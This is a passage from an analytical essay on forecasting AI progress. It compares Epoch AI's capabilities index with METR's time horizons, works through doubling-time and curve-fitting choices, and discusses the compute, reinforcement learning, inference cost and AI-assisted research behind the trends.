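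People's impressions do not always match the distances between scores either. In a version of the fit that included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01 in the paper's units, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 60% larger than the one before it, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual. They also warn that the data on early models are sparse, so the estimate for GPT-3 may be wrong.

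### Converting points into time horizons

To give the scores a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, which gave

$$H = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The horizon $H$ appears to be in minutes and to refer to a 50% success rate, though the paper states neither. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. METR's 50% horizons for these models on its original suite were 5.4 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes.

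The horizon doubles whenever capability rises by $\ln 2 / 3.69$, or 0.19 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the public index, so one unit equals about 24 points and the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. This conversion is approximate because the paper used GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, while the index was originally anchored to the medium setting, according to a comment on the launch post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI uses a round figure of five points per doubling. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months by Epoch AI's figure, or every 3.6 months at 4.5 points per doubling.

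Ho and colleagues fitted this rule to a random 60% of about 26 models and checked it on the rest, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. A single benchmark usually did worse, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. None of these models had a horizon of more than a few hours. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is some evidence that both measure something real, because the two groups built them from different tests and by different methods. But it could also come from a shared distortion. *General capability* argues that researchers design benchmarks in response to existing models, so an acceleration that appears in both measures in 2024 may be an artefact.

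The next table applies the five-point rule to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, starting from GPT-5, and compares the results with METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1.

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the five-point rule | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 141.8 | 69 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 142 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes (starting point) | 214 minutes |
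| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7 hours | about 12 hours |

The rule is right to within a factor of about 2.3, which is good for a range from minutes to half a day. However, it understates the growth from the oldest model, GPT-4, to the newest, Claude Opus 4.6. Between those models, METR's horizon doubled 7.7 times while the ECI rose by 29 points, so each doubling corresponded to fewer than four points. At that ratio, 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every three months. A doubling time calculated from the ECI is therefore uncertain by at least a month, even if the trend lasts.

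GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have practically the same ECI, but METR measured a horizon about 50% longer for Opus. Chance could explain the difference, since METR's confidence intervals overlap widely. Another possible reason is that Claude models are unusually good at programming, which makes up most of METR's tasks. In December 2025, according to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, but METR had measured 4 hours and 49 minutes on TH1.

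Naam applies the five-point rule to the 80% horizon, where the evidence is weaker. The 80% horizon doubles along with the 50% horizon only if the ratio between them is constant across models, and METR's estimates of that ratio have varied.

When the trend is extrapolated, small differences in score produce large differences in time horizon. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4 units, which they converted into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. By their formula, 4.4 units correspond to about 1,900 hours and 4.5 units to about 2,800, so a rounding difference of a tenth of a unit, roughly two ECI points, raises the forecast by almost half. The 2,800 hours equal 17 weeks at 24 hours a day, or 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

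### Which benchmarks count

The index used 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. The organisation looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to extend the index further back in time. It leaves out tests that rank models by Elo rating, because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five that Epoch AI ran itself for the paper, three tested mathematics, one science and one programming. The collection also included games, common-sense questions, creative writing and using a computer's graphical interface. But a benchmark that many models have taken influences the fit more than one with few results. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight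 without adding any questions.

The overall trend does not depend on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues recalculated it a hundred times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results were within about a fifth of it. The benchmarks therefore broadly agree with one another, but this check can't measure the effect of things they all leave out, such as work with colleagues or goals that change along the way.

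A single number also hides differences between models. The formula's predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing test, was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers explain most of the variation. One is close to the ECI, and the other distinguishes models that are strong in programming but weak in vision and mathematics, as Claude models typically are.

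Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The software index is more relevant than the general one to forecasts about software agents, but it is noisier because it uses fewer tests.

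### Revisions and training for the test

Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever it adds data, so an old AI model's score can change without anyone testing it again. GPT-5 nano at its high reasoning setting had an ECI of 138.8 in one edition, and the model has an ECI of 141.1 in the September 2026 edition. Part of such a shift may come from a change of method. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used to score a model's settings separately and now takes the model's best result on each test.

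New data about the anchor models can also stretch or compress the scale. Suppose the data showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 10% closer together than thought, with all other distances unchanged. The two would still be 20 points apart by definition, so every other distance would grow by 11% in points. Claude Fable 5's score would rise from 162.5 to about 163.9. A forecaster who compares scores from different editions could mistake this revision for progress.

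Developers can also raise a model's ECI by training it for the benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 and later by whether any major laboratory had published a score on them, assuming that laboratories train mainly for the benchmarks they report. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points. Random splits often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant.

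The test covered only nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones, too few to rule out an effect of a few points. It also can't detect training that improves performance on benchmark-style questions generally, because that would raise scores in both groups. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far their models are behind the best closed ones.

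Developers may also report results selectively. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. It gives a model a general score only if the model has at least four benchmark results.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public code to make its own index, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. According to a web page titled *Epoch AI*, which the organisation did not write, the AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. In the three-model example, C could be compared with A only through B, so if B had scored 5% instead of 10% on the hard test, C's estimated capability would have risen by 0.75 units.

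AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, even though they look alike. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists an AECI of 159.2 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That number falls between the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in the table of ECI records, but it can't be used to rank Claude Mythos Preview against them.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up avoids this problem because it compares growth rates within the AECI. The AECI may also give more precise estimates for Anthropic's latest models than the ECI, because it uses hundreds of benchmarks. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the internal scores, and they can't check whether Anthropic's staff use the same tests to decide how to train the next model.

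## How fast the trends run and which curve fits them

Growth rates come from fitting a line to METR's or Epoch AI's scores plotted against the models' release dates, and they depend heavily on which models the line covers. METR's best-known figure, a doubling about every seven months, describes models from 2019 to early 2025. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also fitted separate lines to models released since 2023 and since 2024, and both were steeper.

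### The published rates

Other researchers chose other periods. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated METR's doubling time separately for 2024 and for the first months of 2025. Epoch AI found that the ECI's pace changed in April 2024, and has also published separate rates for reasoning models and all other models. The Indian Express quotes METR's comparison of AECI growth before and after October 2025.

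The last column of the table converts each rate into yearly growth of the 50% horizon. For the ECI, it uses Epoch AI's round figure of five points per doubling.

| Measure | Data window | Published rate (95% interval) | Horizon growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to March 2025 | doubles in about 7 months | 3.3 times | METR |
| TH1 | 2019 to November 2025 | doubles in 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times | METR |
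| TH1 | 2023 to November 2025 | doubles in 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times | METR |
| TH1 | 2024 to November 2025 | doubles in 109 days | 10 times | METR |
| TH1.1 | 2023 to November 2025 | doubles in 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | METR |
| TH1.1 | 2024 to November 2025 | doubles in 89 days | 17 times | METR |
| TH1 | 2024 | doubles in about 185 days | 3.9 times | Greenblatt |
| TH1 | January to August 2025 | doubles in about 135 days | 6.5 times | Greenblatt |
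| ECI | December 2021 to April 2024 | about 8 points a year | 3 times | Epoch AI |
| ECI | since April 2024 | about 15 points a year | 8 times | Epoch AI |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year | 2.3 times | Epoch AI |
| ECI, reasoning models | since September 2024 | 14 points a year | 7 times | Epoch AI |
| AECI | since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5–2.8) | | The Indian Express |

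On the original suite, moving the start of the fitted period from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Changing the tasks while keeping the period fixed cuts it by about a fifth, and ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times matter even less. METR's intervals don't account for the choice of period, because every resample uses the same one.

Short windows contain few models, so slopes fitted to them are unstable. METR's original report suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this estimate rested on six data points. The essay's title puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That matches METR's line since 2024 on the old suite, but the line on the new suite implies seventeenfold growth a year.

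Secondary accounts often mix up which period a doubling time covers. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update still shows exponential growth on verifiable tasks, which a program can check automatically. It also says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR published a figure of seven months with that chart. Four months is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023.

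The ECI's pace before 2024 is just as sensitive to the starting date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. The figure of 8 points a year therefore depends mostly on progress up to GPT-4, and Epoch AI advises caution with its scores from before 2023. Progress nearly doubled in speed after April 2024 if the earlier period starts in December 2021, but sped up more than tenfold if it starts with GPT-4, whose score has an uncertainty interval nine points wide. This slow stretch is consistent with METR's warning that growth was unusually slow before the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

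### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Random variation can produce steep stretches, so a steeper line through recent points doesn't prove that growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2. A model in WeirdML V2 has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

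The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and calculated its errors on later models. They then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated this until the data ran out. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

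The ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, three of the four measures, showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. WeirdML V2 showed none, and a single line predicted it best. The researchers suggest that laboratories have not recently trained models for anything like its tight limits on attempts and tools. They also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

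The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and AI labs have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The acceleration may not extend to tasks with results that are harder to check.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For each measure, however, several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. They also ran what they describe as an approximate check of whether removing single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, would change the ranking of the curves. The broad conclusion held under four ways of selecting the data, one of which filled in values between record-setting models so that a burst of releases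 would not be mistaken for faster progress.

### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

If the two-line explanation is right, the acceleration of 2024 was a single event in which the record passed from a slowly improving series of models to a faster one, and growth has been steady since. In December 2024, Epoch AI scored o1 at 142.7 and the best non-reasoning model at 135.2. The 7.5-point gap equals more than a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

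Growth since then looks steady among public models. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But measuring from o1, which came three months after o1-mini, lowers the earlier rate to 11.5 points a year, so growth appears to accelerate.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clear than the lines make it look. Non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and by 11.1 points in the year after it. The change that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 also came five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that models began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at around the same time, so "reasoning" is a loose label for several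 changes.

Forecasters couldn't have used the two-line model in June 2024, because no reasoning model was on the market. They still can't draw the line that would follow the next change of method.

Curves that show the same past growth can give very different forecasts. Suppose the yearly gain in the ECI had climbed smoothly from 7.5 to 15 points over two years. The table shows what four curves with those two slopes imply for the next two years, again at five points per doubling.

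| What happens to the yearly gain | ECI gain over the next two years | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 15 (straight line from now on) | 30 points | 64 times |
| It rises by another 7.5 (quadratic) | 37.5 points | about 180 times |
| It doubles again (exponential) | 43 points | about 400 times |
| It heads for infinity (hyperbolic) | 51 points | about 1,200 times |

The hyperbolic curve has the form

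$$y(t) = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $t_0$ is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. In this example $t_0$ comes 4.8 years after the last measurement. No index can actually become infinite, so a good hyperbolic fit would at most describe growth for a while. But the curve does capture a specific hypothesis, that better models speed up the work of making still better ones, and a forecaster who takes that hypothesis seriously can't rule it out by pointing to a good straight-line fit.

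METR prefers the exponential partly because it fitted the data in its March 2025 paper much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. Those data covered models from early 2019 to March 2025. Epoch AI used models from 2023 onwards, included a year of newer releases, and found that a single exponential predicted METR's horizons worse than curves that allow a change of pace. The two results are compatible because the exponential summarises the full period well but has risen more slowly than the horizons since 2023.

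The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's internal index. On METR's chart, the faster line since October 2025 rises by 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, this second fit predicts a rise of 25 points over the coming year, compared with 29 on METR's line, a difference of a little less than one doubling of the horizon. Both fits include some acceleration because METR's evidence counts against a jump without a change in slope. The estimated acceleration also depends on the newest points. According to Infobae, Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a factor of 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased models.

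The shape of a curve also depends on its vertical scale, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). The same reasoning models improve exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured in ECI points.

METR's scale may even hide some acceleration. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell within a range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If ability had grown at a constant rate, the length of tasks that models could complete would have risen quickly in this range and more slowly after it. METR saw no slowdown, which suggests that ability grew faster after o1 than before.

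### Why the measurements can't locate a ceiling

None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested flattens towards a ceiling, so its test can't show whether growth will level off. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which does flatten, because early data barely constrain where the curve's ceiling would be.

Let $E(t)$ be a horizon that doubles every four months without limit and reaches 16 hours in March 2026. A logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of $L$ hours is

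$$H(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/L}$$

| Ceiling | March 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 hours | 16.0 hours | 45 hours | 609 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 2.0 hours | 15.7 hours | 43 hours | 378 hours |
| 100 hours | 2.0 hours | 13.8 hours | 31 hours | 86 hours |

If time horizons were following a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, the horizon in March 2026 would have been only 14% lower than on a curve with no ceiling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far too wide to reveal such a difference. The growth rate wouldn't have revealed the ceiling either. Growth on a logistic curve slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling reached, so at 13.8 hours the doubling time would have lengthened from 4.0 to 4.6 months. METR's published doubling times vary much more than that depending on the time window chosen.

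The November figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about a working week. Given uncertainties of this size, that fits all three rows, but by the end of 2027 the rows differ by a factor of seven. Moss's reanalysis of METR's results came to a similar conclusion about rival curves.

The example gives no reason to believe in a ceiling of 100 hours. Evidence for that ceiling would have to come from outside the curve, such as a known limit on chips, data or training methods, and so would evidence that there is no ceiling.

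### From 16 hours to the end of 2027

A worked extrapolation shows how much the published rates differ in practice. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026, METR's lower limit for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. December 2027 is 21 months later. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles three times:

$$16 \times 2^{21/7} = 16 \times 8 = 128 \text{ hours}$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles 5.8 times and reaches $16 \times 57$, or about 910 hours. The table also lists METR's other doubling times, rounded to a tenth of a month.

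| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | TH1, 2019 to March 2025 | 128 hours | 3 |
| 5.4 months | TH1, since 2023 | about 240 hours | 6 |
| 4.3 months | TH1.1, since 2023 | about 470 hours | 12 |
| 3.6 months | TH1, since 2024 | about 910 hours | 23 |
| 2.9 months | TH1.1, since 2024 | about 2,400 hours | 60 |

METR published all five rates, yet the forecasts range from three weeks of work to more than a year, with the highest 19 times the lowest. By comparison, the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5 is about four times the lower end. For Opus 4.6 it is 13 times, a wider interval than any in METR's January table.

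An error in the starting horizon multiplies every later value by the same factor, but an error in the doubling time compounds. The gap between the seven-month and 2.9-month forecasts becomes wider than the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 after 10 months and the one for Opus 4.6 after 18. By December 2027, the choice of window therefore matters more than the error bars on any of these models. Rejecting the 2.9-month rate narrows the range to a factor of seven, and the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 would then remain larger than the gap between the forecasts until mid-2028.

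The choice of window has already changed forecasts. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the beginning of 2026, and the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

Both extremes in the table depend on which models are included. The seven-month line relies heavily on models from before 2023, which developers trained by different methods. The lines since 2024 include the change to reasoning models, and if that change caused a one-off jump, they overstate the growth rate before and after it. Leaving out everything before o1 avoids the jump but leaves very few models to fit. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3.3 months. Because this window is so short, the error bar on Opus 4.6 alone makes the growth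 rate uncertain. The doubling time was 4.7 months if the model's true horizon was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66 hours.

A later starting point narrows the range of forecasts because the rates have less time to diverge. Starting from 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a doubling time of seven months gives about 180 hours in December 2027, 3.6 months gives about 720, and 2.9 months gives about 1,400. The rise from 16 to 40 hours in six months would correspond to a doubling every four and a half months. This is weak evidence, since the 16 hours were only a lower limit and METR had changed its tasks in between.

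## What drives the trends and whether it can continue

Forecasts that extend trends in time horizons or the ECI need a causal explanation of why those trends will continue. The essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes this argument about forecasts of AI revenue, citing a joke chart from The Economist that extended the number of blades on a razor to predict when the first 14-bladed one would arrive. AI progress has known causes. Developers have bought more compute, found better algorithms, expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each task and, most recently, had AI do part of the research. These causes have grown at different rates and have different limits.

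### Training compute and the supply of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Some of this money pays for serving customers and running experiments, so spending is only a rough guide to training compute.

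If Anthropic's annualised spending kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that capital expenditure on AI totals close to $1 trillion a year. Another year of growth at this rate is plausible, but after three more years Anthropic alone would be spending more than twice what the whole industry now invests.

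Customers and investors have to provide the money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate when he wrote in 2026. Part of this speed-up comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

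Chip production sets another limit. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply and that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, more slowly than either company's spending. Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Suppose these developers together use 40% of the world's AI compute, and their use grows as fast as their spending. They would be using all of it in about six years if their use tripled each year, or in about two years if it quadrupled. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

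### Better algorithms and the compute they need

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute a year, it gives about an elevenfold annual increase in effective compute.

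If compute stopped growing, it might seem that the 2.8-fold gain would continue. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. Whitfill and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way. In a simplified version of their model, the horizon $H$ depends on compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$, and $A$ itself grows with compute:

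$$H = (A \cdot C)^{\gamma} \qquad A = C^{\varphi} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \ln H = \gamma(1+\varphi)\ln C$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and $\varphi$ sets how strongly algorithms respond to compute. Because both are constant, the horizon grows in fixed proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale. Halving compute growth on that scale, from fourfold to twofold a year, would therefore lengthen the horizon's doubling time from, for example, four months to eight.

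To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared training compute with time horizons within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line with the same slope in both families. This supports the link between compute and horizon when the algorithm stays the same, but it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that developing better algorithms requires more compute, which the researchers call contestable. That assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware.

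If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, the model implies that some milestones will arrive much later than they would on a straight extension of the trend. A one-month horizon at an 80% success rate, for example, would arrive seven years later.

A slowdown in compute growth matters much less for nearer milestones. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon that doubles every four months reaches 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, by January 2028. If compute growth halved then, the slowdown would come too late to affect a forecast of "weeks". It would delay a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, from mid-2028 to early 2029.

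### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Compute growth was fairly steady, so the spread of reinforcement learning is a better explanation for why horizons grew faster after 2024. Early reasoning models used very little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply that amount many times while adding little to total compute. The table shows this for a model with 100 units of pretraining compute.

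| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute add almost nothing to the total compute budget, while the last makes it more than five times as large. After that, if a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes about 20 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore forecasts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of compute spending.

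Ord makes the same argument with larger numbers. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He also thinks reinforcement learning uses compute perhaps a million times less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining a model gets feedback on every token, whereas an agent may write many thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether it completed the task.

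Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, and they flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one AI chip, to fit curves of the form

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R$ is the success rate on a held-out set of problems, $R_0$ is the rate before reinforcement learning, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. If $B = 1$, the model would make 91% of the possible gain with ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% with a hundred times.

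Curves fitted to the early part of training correctly predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. Different training recipes had different performance ceilings, while many technical details changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling. A developer can therefore forecast the result of training longer with the same recipe and problems. Forecasting the next two years of progress is harder because developers also change the recipe, add harder problems and start from larger models, all of which can raise the ceiling.

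Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster in October 2026 than a year earlier, with no sign of the predicted slowdown. That doesn't refute the argument, since the prediction covers the period through 2027 and something else may have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning.

### Inference compute and the cost of agents

Reasoning models also improved by writing much longer answers, which use more inference compute. Developers pay for training compute once, but they or their customers pay for inference compute every time an agent runs. Ord argues that scores have risen partly because developers spend more to run the models, and that some models already cost nearly as much as a person for an hour's worth of work. If so, agents that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily do them economically.

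Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a new ability doesn't stay expensive for long. Both can be right, because Ord looks at the newest models and Epoch AI looks at a fixed level of performance. Suppose an agent first manages a month-long project at a hundred times what a customer would pay. If the price of that ability falls by 90% a year, the project becomes affordable two years later. So forecasts of what agents can do at any price may come true well before forecasts of widespread use.

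The supply of inference is growing, too. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing capacity, because running an agent also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Whether this growth is enough depends on how much inference longer tasks need. If inference per task rose in proportion to task length, an eightfold increase in the horizon would require eight times the inference to do the same number of tasks. A 4.6-fold increase in capacity would not cover that unless models also became more efficient.

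The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending beyond which an agent costs more than people would for the same progress. METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 worth of human effort put into the contest.

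On this task, agents ran out of profitable ideas long before people did. However, METR tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic claims that the later Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and performs similarly with 26% fewer steps on average. Both changes should raise its expenditure horizon.

### AI's help with AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, it can accelerate algorithmic progress and offset a slowdown elsewhere. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises on careers and AI risk, reports Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work Claude does from start to finish. The share rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

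It is much harder to tell how far this speeds up progress. METR's July post on the expenditure horizon (METR, 2026) collected estimates of individual productivity. Staff surveyed for the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview reported gains of about fourfold, while a METR survey found about twofold. Both reports urged great caution in interpreting the answers. Four of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on its scaffold.

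Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this meant a researcher's total output had more than doubled, if each line was as good and as concise as before. AI models may write wordier code than people do, which would weaken the conclusion. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling assumptions.

Even a reliable figure for productivity wouldn't give the speed of progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Economists often describe two inputs that can only partly replace each other with the formula

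$$S = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $S$ is the speed of research, $L$ is research labour, $K$ is experiment compute, and all three start at 1. The lower $\rho$ is, the more a shortage of one input holds back the other. The table uses $\rho = -0.4$, a value from debates about automated research, and keeps compute fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Increase in the speed of research |
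|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 2.6 times |
| 40 times | 3.4 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times |

Under these assumptions, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research less than sixfold unless they also had more compute. A higher $\rho$ would raise this limit, and a $\rho$ of zero or above would remove it.

Anthropic once estimated that to double overall progress, AI assistance would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much as its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate, arguing that researchers working 40 times as fast would far more than double the speed of progress. In the table, that speedup more than triples the speed of progress, and a fivefold increase in labour is enough to double it. Depending on which estimate is used, the same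 survey result can therefore mean that a company is close to doubling its speed of progress or very far from it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on much better data. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and spending on agents, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive.

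METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed, though some disagreement remained. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (1.5–2.8) since October 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a factor of about two.

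Earlier estimates were lower. thezvi notes that six weeks before, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The Indian Express lists three of the unreleased models behind METR's higher figure, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

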